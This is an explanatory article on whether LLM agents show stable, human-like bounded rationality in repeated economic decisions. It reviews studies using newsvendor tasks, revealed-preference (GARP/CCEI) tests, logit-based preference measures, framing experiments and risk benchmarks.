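# Whether LLM agents show stable, human-like bounded rationality in repeated economic decisions

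## What is bounded rationality, and how would it show in an LLM agent?

Bounded rationality is the idea that people make decisions using workable shortcuts because they lack the time, information or computing ability to find the best choice. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed it in the 1940s and 1950s as an alternative to the economic theory that people always pick the best available option. Since 2023, researchers have applied the idea to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use these models in place of people in simulated markets, household surveys and laboratory games, often arguing that the models' mistakes resemble human ones. In this research, an LLM agent is a language model that receives a situation and a goal in text, returns a decision such as a price or quantity, and receives the outcome with the next request. Whether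 such an agent is boundedly rational depends on how the term is defined, and Simon's definition was fairly specific.

### Simon's alternative to economic man

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the idea of "economic man", who has very good knowledge of his options and their consequences, a stable ranking of outcomes, and the skill to calculate which option ranks highest. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) restates the textbook version for AI shoppers, in which a consumer with income *a* who faces prices *p* chooses the bundle of goods *x* with the highest utility *U(x)* among the bundles that satisfy *px ≤ a*. Simon saw no evidence that people carry out such calculations in choices of any complexity, and often they plainly could not. By his rough count, eight moves by each player from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴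 legal continuations. In two positions he tried, looking only for a clearly good move cut the search to fewer than 100 continuations.

In Simon's account, people search until they find something good enough. His example is a homeowner who receives offers one after another, sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and sells as soon as an offer reaches it. Psychologists call such a standard an aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory offers come easily and falls when they are scarce. Simon's appendix also derives the optimal acceptance price for any given day, which equals what the owner can expect to get by keeping the house that day and setting every later acceptance price optimally. The formula is correct but of little help to the owner, who would need the probabilities of all future offers to apply it. Simon's owner instead starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

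In a 1956 paper, Simon used the word "satisfice" for choosing an option that is good enough, and argued that the structure of the environment can make a very simple rule work well. Bounded rationality therefore requires both a limit on information or computation and a procedure that copes tolerably with that limit, so making mistakes is not enough to qualify.

Economics largely moved away from bounded rationality. In 1961 John Muth, who had worked with Simon on production planning, proposed that people's expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". This became the assumption of rational expectations, that agents' forecasts equal the average outcome implied by the true model of the economy. Individual forecasts may be wrong, but the errors have no pattern that anyone could have used. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business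 Organizations*, Simon (1978) found it somewhat ironic that Muth had based a defence of perfect rationality on a special case from their planning work. The team had assumed a convenient shape for the firm's costs to make the problem computable, which to Simon was satisficing. Simon's larger objection was that Muth's hypothesis makes the process of decision irrelevant, since economists need not study how people forecast if everyone arrives at the correct forecast. Bounded rationality requires studying that process because two procedures can produce different choices in the same situation.

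In the lecture, Simon also warned against treating downward-sloping demand curves as support for utility maximisation, as economists had done. He quoted the economist Gary Becker, a proponent of the theory, as saying that many decision rules, including irrational ones, would produce the same slope, because a price change alters what people can afford. So if a language model buys less when the price goes up, that is only weak evidence that it maximises utility.

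### Noise, bias, heuristics and incompetence

A small inventory problem distinguishes four things that are often called irrationality. A newsvendor must order papers before knowing the day's demand, and unsold copies are worthless by evening. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which re-runs classic management experiments with LLMs, describes the version that Schweitzer and Cachon gave human participants in 2000. Each unit sells for 12 francs and costs the newsvendor 3 francs in one condition and 9 in the other. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

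In the 3-franc condition, one more unit earns 9 francs if a customer wants it and loses 3 if nobody does. Adding units raises expected profit until the probability that the order covers all demand reaches the critical ratio, which is 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75, so the best order is 225. When the unit cost is 9 francs, the ratio falls to 3/12, or 0.25, and the best order is 75. People order too few in the first condition and too many in the second. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of LLMs as inventory managers, describes the common explanation that people start from an available number, such as average demand or yesterday's demand, and adjust from it.

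Suppose an agent faces the 3-franc condition a hundred times. If its orders scatter widely around the optimum of 225, the agent is noisy, and most of its orders are wrong but their average is about right. If they cluster tightly around 180, the agent is biased, and averaging will not remove the error because the orders miss in the same direction. Economists write utility as *U(x) = V + ε*, where *V* is the systematic part and *ε* the random part. Reusens and colleagues point out that behavioural biases belong to the systematic part.

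A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information, and how well it works depends on where the agent uses it. For example, the rule "order the average demand" ignores cost. In the 3-franc condition, an order of 150 earns about 903 francs a round on average, compared with 1,017 for the best order, a modest loss for an agent that skips the calculation. In the 9-franc condition, the same order earns an average of 3 francs, compared with 114 for the best order. A satisficer would find 3 francs unsatisfactory and look for another rule, so someone who kept ordering 150 for thirty rounds would be behaving less adaptively than Simon described.

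Bounded rationality also differs from plain incompetence. An agent might order 400 units when demand never exceeds 300, or order more because the cost has gone up. These errors neither save effort nor help the agent cope with a limit, so counting them as bounded rationality would make the term cover every failure.

These cannot be distinguished by averages alone. An agent that picks a number from 1 to 300 at random will order about 150 on average in both conditions, which is too low in the first and too high in the second, just as human orders tend to be. Distinguishing them requires examining the individual orders and whether they respond to the cost at all.

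### *Homo silicus*

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed the idea behind much of the research on LLM agents, which is to treat an LLM as a *Homo silicus*, a computational counterpart to the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. The researcher gives the model money, information and preferences, puts it in a scenario, and records its choices. The model may answer as people do because its training text includes people discussing what to buy, how to bargain and what to do when prices rise, and because developers train it further to respond much as a person would. But the training text also includes most published social science, so the model may reproduce a famous result from memory.

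Their first draft used versions of GPT-3, and a February 2026 revision uses dozens of later models. In one experiment, the agents chose between two ways of dividing money with another person. Without an assigned persona, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek each answered consistently, but their answers differed from one another's and from those of the human participants. Agents told to care only about fairness, total payoff or their own payoff mostly did so. The economists mixed these types in proportions that fitted the human choices, then tested the mixture on a different set of games, where it cut the squared error from 0.182 to 0.094.

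Becker's point also applies to their simulation of hiring. Across 43 models, a minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by about $1.31 an hour, but the simulated employer had to hire somebody, so pay would be expected to rise under any decision rule. The minimum wage also shifted hiring towards applicants with roughly one to three more months of experience, which is better evidence of a trade-off.

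Another of their experiments raises a harder problem, which is that a model may imitate a cognitive limit it doesn't have. The agents put a value on sets of boxes, some containing money and some empty. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek often gave the correct expected value. When the prompt described the agent as "very bad at math", the same models overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, as human subjects do, although their computing ability had not changed. Horton and colleagues infer, plausibly, that the models have learned how people respond to complexity. From the answers alone, it can be hard to tell whether a model is imitating a limit or is subject to it.

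### One round, step by step

*LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM as a system that estimates the probability of the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Software picks one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature, *T*, controls how random the pick is. The standard method raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives "150" a probability of 60% and "200" a probability of 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 69% and 31%, and near zero the answer is almost always 150. A model that gives one answer a probability of 99% will rarely give another, even at a temperature of 1.

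In the newsvendor task, the researcher's program sends the model instructions that give the costs and prices, the range of demand, the number of rounds and the goal of maximising profit. Suppose each unit costs 3 francs and sells for 12, and the model orders 180 units. The program draws a demand of 95 and calculates the profit, 12 × 95 − 3 × 180 = 600 francs. It adds the order, demand and profit to a history, then sends the instructions again with that history to get the second order.

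The feedback in this round is misleading. The best order, 225, would have earned only 465 francs, while an order of 95 would have earned 855. An agent that now cuts its order towards 95 is chasing demand, as people often do in experiments, even though each demand draw is independent. An agent that stays at 180 may have understood this or may have ignored the result, and it takes more rounds to tell which.

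The model itself retains nothing between calls, so, as Horton and colleagues note, the agents have no memory unless the researcher supplies their previous decisions. An agent's memory window is the number of its own earlier answers that it sees. With a window of three, the agent no longer sees its first-round answer on the fifth call.

Simon remarked in 1955 that part of what economists call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism", because an organism's computing limits constrain it as external facts do. With LLM agents, some apparent limits of the model are actually set by the researcher's program. These include the memory window, the temperature, the detail of the feedback, the number of rounds, and whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. If an agent sees only the last three rounds, its failure to account for a run of high demand ten rounds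 ago isn't evidence that the model has a short memory. How the agent uses the text it is given does belong to the model, for instance whether it gets the critical ratio right and how much weight it puts on the latest demand. Researchers can check whether a setting affects the behaviour by changing that setting alone.

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) ran this kind of check in *Large Language Newsvendor*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B the formula for the best order, and the ordering biases persisted, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. They conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture, but this result does not establish that. Errors in applying the formula, or a prompt that nudges the model towards mid-range orders, would produce the same biases.

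### Six tests

"Stable" and "human-like" cover several properties that need not occur together, so it takes six tests to check them.

1. The agent repeats itself. A second run with the same instructions, history and settings gives much the same choices.
2. Its choices are coherent, meaning that they fit one set of preferences. An agent that takes A over B and B over C does not take C over A.
3. Irrelevant wording does not move it. Where a new description with the same payoffs does change the choice, there is a framing effect.
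4. Its errors have the direction and also the size of human errors.
5. It changes over time as people do, including the ways in which people fail to learn.
6. A population of agents is as varied as a population of people. Economists call this spread between individuals heterogeneity.

The first three tests concern stability and the last three concern resemblance to people. These two aims conflict somewhat, because people are swayed by framing and don't always make the same choice when a decision is repeated. An agent unaffected by wording is more stable than a person but, in that respect, less human-like. A perfectly rational agent would pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, because it would make no errors to compare with people's.

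The newsvendor results of Liu and colleagues show why the fourth test matters. All three models ordered too much and too little in the same situations as people. But GPT-4 deviated by up to 70% more than the human benchmark, while GPT-4o came close to the optimum, so a researcher who checked only the direction of the errors would have called both models human-like.

The clearest case of a stable agent that does not resemble people comes from an auction experiment. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet play a seller who sets a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, in 60 successive auctions. Each model played 40 agents, with age, gender and field of study taken from real participants. The researchers ran each configuration three times, and the sequences of choices correlated above 0.99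 between runs. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference.

The models' profits were also close to human profits, at 33.0 to 34.5 per round against 32.8, but their reserve prices were lower and less varied. Human reserve prices averaged 27.3 with a standard deviation of 23.3, while the models' averages ranged from 16.1 to 23.4 with standard deviations between 7.6 and 11.7. The similar profits are weak evidence of human-like behavior because a seller's earnings depend mostly on the bidders' valuations unless the reserve price is very high. The standard deviations pool all agents and rounds, so they don't separate differences between individuals from each individual's changes over time.

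The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They show why raising the temperature is a poor substitute for a varied population. In these auctions, it barely changed the agents' choices. At best, a higher temperature makes each agent's choices less consistent, but it does not give forty sellers different habits.

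## Do an agent's choices fit one set of preferences?

Economists can check whether an agent's choices are coherent without knowing what it wants, using a method called revealed preference. If the agent buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, they infer that it likes the chosen basket at least as much. The agent's choices are coherent if all these inferred rankings fit one fixed set of preferences.

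### How the test works

Suppose an agent has an income of 12 to spend on two goods. At prices (1, 2) it buys 2 units of the first good and 5 of the second, written (2, 5), for 2 + 10 = 12. At prices (2, 1) it buys (5, 2), again for 12. Each time, the basket it turned down would have cost only 9. The first choice implies that the agent prefers (2, 5) to (5, 2), and the second implies the reverse, so no single ranking fits both choices.

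Longer chains of choices can produce the same contradiction, and the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules it out for chains of any length. Let *pₜ* be the prices in round *t* and *xₜ* the basket the agent bought. The agent directly reveals a preference for *xₜ* over *xₛ* if it could have afforded *xₛ* in round *t*, meaning that *pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ*. These preferences form chains, so an agent that reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C also reveals one for A over C. The choices violate GARP if such a chain leads from *xₜ* to *xₛ* but *xₜ* would have cost strictly less than *xₛ* in round *s*.

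The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if all of the choices maximise a single well-behaved utility function. It follows, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, that once a set of choices passes, no further test of the same choices can show that they don't maximise a utility function.

Since GARP is pass or fail, Afriat later added the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how badly choices fail. To compute it, one multiplies every budget by a factor *e* between 0 and 1 and counts an alternative as affordable only if it fits the reduced budget. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the rejected baskets cost 9 out of 12, so the contradiction lasts until *e* falls to 9/12 and the CCEI is 0.75. This means the inconsistency wastes roughly up to a quarter of the agent's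 money. As Andrews notes, the CCEI can equal 1 for choices that fail GARP if a rejected basket cost exactly the whole budget, though random prices make such ties extremely unlikely.

### Language models in budget tasks

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at new prices. The economists ran the 25 rounds 100 times for each of four pairs of goods, and gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample.

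| Choice between | GPT-3.5 | Human subjects | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, 81 to 95 of every 100 runs contained no GARP violations, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not lower the scores. By comparison, 99.9% of simulated agents that picked allocations at random violated GARP.

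The model's coherence depended on the format of the question. The standard prompt gave prices as "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the budgets stayed the same but the coherence scores fell, most of all in decisions about sharing money with a stranger. The scores also fell when the model had to pick from 11 listed allocations. Both changes made people less consistent too, but by a smaller amount. Chen and colleagues conjecture that in an unfamiliar format the model defaulted to phrases common in its training text, such as a "50-50 split".

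Larger models soon showed less of this weakness. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000 for risk and at least 0.994 for sharing. Llama scored 0.953 for risk and 0.968 for sharing, and Qwen scored 0.980 and 0.994. Only the two small models scored lower when either given a multiple-choice format or asked for all 25 decisions at once instead of one by one.

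Assigning the models a gender, age or occupation made no significant difference to any score. This may not hold for every persona. Andrews cites an experiment by Wen (2025) in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

### Fixed rules also score 1

People score below 1 on this measure, so GPT-4o's choices are more coherent than theirs and therefore less human-like. Dembo, Kariv, Polisson and Quah note in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) that rich data on individuals almost always contain some violations. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) applied the test to an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three assets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.870.

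A score inside the human range isn't strong evidence that a model chooses like a person, either. Human averages depend on the design, since more rounds and more goods leave more room for contradictions. In the studies that Wang and colleagues list, human averages for risk run from 0.881 to 0.980. Llama's 0.953 falls in that range, but that doesn't show that Llama makes the same mistakes as people. Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test, comparing single scores drawn at random from a model and from human subjects, and all four models passed. Presumably perfect scores are common enough among people that a model that always gets one doesn't stand out.

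An agent can also score 1 without weighing any trade-offs. If it always spends everything on the first good, its choices never contradict each other, whatever the prices. Chen and colleagues tried to rule out such trivial consistency by checking that GPT-3.5 bought less of a good when its relative price rose, which it did more reliably than people. But Becker's point about demand curves applies here too. An agent that always spends half its money on each good buys less of a good when its price rises, and it also scores 1.

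The preferences Chen and colleagues estimated from the choices suggest that GPT-3.5 may have used such a rule. They fitted a utility function that can be written as *αx₁^ρ + (1 − α)x₂^ρ*, where *α* is the weight on one of the two goods and *ρ* controls how readily the agent swaps one for the other. For people, *α* ranged from 0.513 to 0.735 across the four tasks and *ρ* from 0.330 to 0.981. For GPT-3.5, *α* stayed between 0.501 and 0.512 and *ρ* between 0.466 and 0.520, so the model traded meat against tomatoes almost exactly as it traded its own money against a stranger's.

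When *α* and *ρ* both equal 0.5, the best allocation is simply to divide the points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys 3 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, 75 points go to meat and 25 to tomatoes. An agent could follow this rule without considering what the goods are. The estimates for GPT-3.5 are very close to what the rule would produce, but they don't prove that GPT-3.5 used it.

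Stricter scores detect some fixed rules but not others. *Ever since Ellsberg* describes versions of the CCEI that also require an agent to avoid plainly inferior gambles or to maximise expected utility. Suppose two assets are equally likely to pay out and cost 2 and 1 per unit. An agent that puts its whole income of 12 into the more expensive one gets an even chance of 6, when it could have had an even chance of 12 from the cheaper one. It passes GARP but fails the stricter versions. The proportional rule passes even the strictest version because it maximises the expected square root of the payoff.

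Choices made by a heuristic can be perfectly coherent, so the CCEI cannot distinguish an agent that optimises from one that follows a heuristic. The CCEI also ignores the order of rounds, so an agent whose preferences shift with experience may score worse than one whose preferences never change.

### Preferences read from inside the model

Budget tasks record what an agent chose but not how strongly it favoured that choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, got at the strength of preference by making models answer with a single token. The prompt describes two investment portfolios, A and B, by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and ends with "I choose Option". Before it answers, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *uᵢ*, called a logit. At temperature *τ*, the probability of token *i* is

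*P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)*.

Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s, when Daniel McFadden developed the logit model of human choice. In that model, each option has the value *uᵢ + τεᵢ*, where *εᵢ* is a random disturbance from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. For a given *εᵢ*, the probability that a rival *j* has a lower total than option *i* is *exp(−e^(−εᵢ) · e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ))*. Multiplying these probabilities over all rivals and averaging over *εᵢ* gives the probability of choosing option *i*, *1 / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)*, which is the formula above.

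The odds of A against B therefore depend only on the gap between their logits. At a temperature of 1, a model with a gap of 1 in A's favor chooses A over B about 73% of the time. Economists have to estimate this gap from many choices when they study people, but they can read it directly from an open-weight model, whose internals are public. For proprietary models, Buchanan and Foster estimated it from repeated answers.

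The equivalence comes from how software picks tokens, so it would hold even for a model that answered nonsense. Whether the logits behave like preferences is a separate question that has to be tested. Buchanan and Foster tested it in June 2026 on 12 models, all answering without a reasoning stage. The models included Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, but also GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024.

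On the economic content of the choice, the models did well:

- **Monotonicity.** When one portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it every time.
- **Continuity.** When a portfolio improved step by step from worse than a reference portfolio to better, every model's preference passed through indifference on the way.
- **Transitivity.** Eleven models ranked at least 95.7% of the scored triples of portfolios without a cycle. Claude 4.5 Haiku managed 85.7%, a figure that appears in the results table although the text gives 95.7% as the minimum.

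Buchanan and Foster calculated these scores after showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which cancels any advantage an option gets from being listed first. An agent in actual use sees only one order, so its choices may be less coherent than the scores suggest.

The order of the options affected the models' choices a good deal. When the portfolios under A and B were identical, an unbiased model would give each label half the probability and score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.000 and 0.836, and nine of them were below 0.1. In their main text, Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since either label leads to the same portfolio, but results in their appendix contradict this. Among seven open-weight models, position never decided the outcome when one portfolio was plainly better, but it decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk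 and 42% of choices between portfolios of about equal estimated value. The 14% is more serious than the 42%, because a model has to break near-ties somehow.

Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both A and B should not change the odds of choosing A over B. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds, though a model that was already nearly certain of its choice can still make the same one after a change that large.

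This comparison also makes models with weak preferences look better, because they have little preference to shift. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B towards the same attitude to risk but with different strengths of preference. The score fell from 0.948 to 0.496 as the strength quadrupled.

### How much risk the models accept

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, both in percent, at *V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)*. A positive *β* means risk aversion. It was positive for all 12 models and varied nearly fourfold, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B).

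The difference in *β* is large enough to change decisions. For example, a safer portfolio might have a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one 12% and 30%. With Qwen's *β*, the formula values the safer portfolio at about 4.6 and the riskier one at about 8.8, so it predicts that Qwen will choose the riskier one. With Ministral's *β*, the values are about 3.6 and 0.1, so it predicts that Ministral will choose the safer one.

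These numbers don't reliably describe a model family. GPT-4o (0.007) and GPT-4o mini (0.004) come from the same company but differ more than Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which are both at 0.004. Ministral's estimate also drops to 0.0043 when the same question is worded differently, so much of the spread may come from the prompt.

Reasoning before answering affects how well a model's choices fit one set of preferences, but the evidence on how is mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models with a built-in reasoning mode satisfied the axioms of expected-utility theory more often when that mode was on. They also moved towards maximising the expected payoff, and their attitude to losses became less human. Qwen3-4B, which the researchers studied most closely, showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains,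 yet it avoided gambles with unknown odds almost completely.

Buchanan and Foster instead asked four ordinary models to write an explanation before choosing. The effect of position grew in all four, and it grew more than the strength of their preferences did. A written explanation evidently isn't equivalent to a trained reasoning mode, at least in small models.

### Stated principles and actual choices

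An agent's choices may fit together and still conflict with the principles it endorses. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) measured this conflict using 23 general questions, each with several concrete scenarios. It asked each general question in ten wordings and compared how often the model endorsed a principle with how often its choices in the scenarios followed that principle. The average gap was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4.1, the gap ranged from 20 points on fairness questions to 62 on reciprocity questions, and on one question about risk the model reversed itself completely.

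But some of these gaps are not contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the scenario, the model plays "Peter" and chooses between a better-paid woman and a more attractive one. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still choose the better-paid woman for Peter without contradicting itself. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. Its scenario forces a choice between "she" and "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option.

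Some scenarios also change the stakes. A model that would sacrifice one person to save five, but not to save two, may be applying a stable threshold. The results of Gu and colleagues show that a model's general statements are a poor guide to its decisions, but they are weaker evidence that the decisions themselves are incoherent.

### Training for consistency

If coherence is desirable, developers could train for it. Andrews proposes giving a language model synthetic budget problems during training and penalising it by 1 − CCEI. This method requires no human labels, but it has not yet been tested in an experiment. A model could reduce the penalty to zero by always spending its whole budget on the first good. Andrews accepts that coherence does not limit what the model pursues, so other training signals are still necessary.

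Buchanan and Foster went further and trained Llama-3.1-8B towards specific preferences. For target *β* values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new portfolios. Training also nearly eliminated the effect of position on the model's choices between identical portfolios. So the preferences their title calls "innate" are fairly easy to replace.

Aguiar and Kashaev instead used GARP to help predict people's choices. They trained Chronos-2, a time-series forecasting model rather than a language model, on the choices of simulated consumers who satisfied GARP. The model then predicted the later choices of the 154 human subjects from their first 35 rounds. The prediction error fell by 31% for the next round and by 17–18% over longer horizons. At a horizon of ten rounds, the forecasts improved for 121 of the 154 people.

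Training on perfectly consistent examples helped the model predict people who mostly weren't consistent. But Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model only with the untrained one and with random guesses. They didn't test a version trained on simulated consumers who respond to prices but violate GARP, so it isn't clear whether the gain came from the examples' consistency or from learning how budgets and prices work.

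## How much do wording and presentation change the decision?

The best-known demonstration of a framing effect is an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants read that a disease was likely to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first.

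People tend to avoid risk when outcomes are framed as gains and to accept it when the same outcomes are framed as losses. A language model that reverses its choice like this is unstable in a human-like way. Other models react to details that people mostly ignore, such as the letter in front of an option or the file format of the answer, which makes them less stable without making them more human-like. The position effects that Buchanan and Foster found are another example of this sensitivity.

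### Famous questions put to older models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 models. The models were released between 2022 and 2024, so the results are dated. From each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama), they chose a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one, which allows comparisons by size and generation. Each model answered every question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5.

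One question offers the agent the same choice in two versions. In the first, the agent has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both versions, the sure option leaves it with $1,500 and the gamble leaves it with either $1,000 or $2,000. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people in 1979, 84% chose the sure option in the first version and 31% in the second.

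GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and gambled on the loss in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the sure amount in both versions every time. Kahneman and Tversky had given the matching gain and loss versions to separate groups, but Bini and colleagues put both in one prompt and told the models to treat them separately. Three of the models still reversed their choice every time, which reproduces the direction of the human effect but none of its variation.

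Six of the 16 questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to losses or to unknown odds. The other ten concern beliefs, and one of these tests the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Of the four large models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B mostly answered as people do on three of the preference questions, Claude 3 Opus on four and Gemini 1.5 Pro on five. Gemini answered all ten belief questions rationally, GPT-4 and Claude eight each, and Llama five.

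The same difference between preferences and beliefs appeared across model generations. The newer large models gave rational answers to preference questions 23 percentage points less often than the older models did, and to belief questions 41 points more often. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same directions, by 33 points on preference questions and 24 on belief questions. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make its beliefs more accurate.

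Memory could produce the same pattern. Textbooks give the correct answer to famous belief questions, but for preference questions they report what most people chose. A model with better recall would then look more rational on belief questions and more human on preference questions, even if it made decisions the same way.

Two further experiments partly address this objection by using new material. In the first, models saw a chart of 40 values from a random series and forecast the values that followed. The large models judged fairly accurately how long a high or low value tends to last, while the small ones overestimated it, as people do. In the second, models saw a stock's price chart and decided how much to invest. Larger models' investments depended more on visually striking price movements, which also influence human investors, though for GPT this was clear on only one of two measures.

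More surprisingly, the large models in the forecasting experiment made more biased forecasts when the prompt described the type of formula behind the series. The same information had made no difference to people's forecasts.

Bini and colleagues then tried to correct the biases by changing the prompt. Asking the model, in one sentence, to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. Casting it as a "real-world retail investor" instead lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points. For three questions about risk, they also added more detailed help to the rational-investor sentence. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no significant difference. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to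 avoid the mistakes it described, cut the share of rational answers by 29 points and raised the share of human-like ones by 20.

They attribute this to information overload. But the summary also describes the typical human answers in detail, and that alone may have made those answers more likely.

### One gamble asked many ways

Newer models handle risk more by plain calculation than older ones did, according to *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026). The benchmark gave models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, where a token is an abstract point in a game. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens in 11 steps, and each model faced each step 50 times.

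A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it is indifferent between taking that amount and gambling. If it gambles when offered a sure 7 tokens but takes a sure 8, its certainty equivalent is about 7.5. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so this model is risk-averse. A model that maximises the average payoff gambles at 9 and is indifferent at 10. If it takes the sure 10, its estimated certainty equivalent is about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral in the benchmark.

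The researchers define two measures of stability. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the model gets the same prompt repeatedly. Perturbation stability is the largest difference in the certainty equivalent between versions of the prompt that differ only in ways that should not matter. Some versions change the order of the options, the answer format, whether the 11 offers come together or separately, or whether the model explains its reasoning first. Another 37 versions reword the prompt, for example from "50% chance" to "5 in 10 times". A further 31 add a sentence, such as a note that a financial adviser will review the answer. The term "permutation stability" also appears in the results, apparently meaning sampling stability in one place and perturbation stability in another.

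Both measures are spreads, so a lower number means a steadier model. The researchers write that stability "decreases" across generations, but this means the models became steadier. They tested 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, and the spread generally shrank with each generation, with a few exceptions among the small models around GPT-5.4. Within each generation, larger models were steadier. The full-size models also became less risk-averse. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49.

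Four models from 2026 took a wider test that included the rewordings and added sentences. The table gives the spread in tokens.

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
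| Offers together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but their own figures show that it is the least stable by a wide margin. The rows for rewordings and added sentences also exclude the 20% of versions that moved the model most, so some wordings may have had an effect even where those rows show zero.

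The researchers attribute the trend to newer models choosing by calculating the average payoff, which gives the same answer however the question is presented. Consistent with this, the older GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the offers together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. If this explanation is right, the newer models' consistency comes from a procedure they apply to simple gambles and need not reflect a stable attitude to risk.

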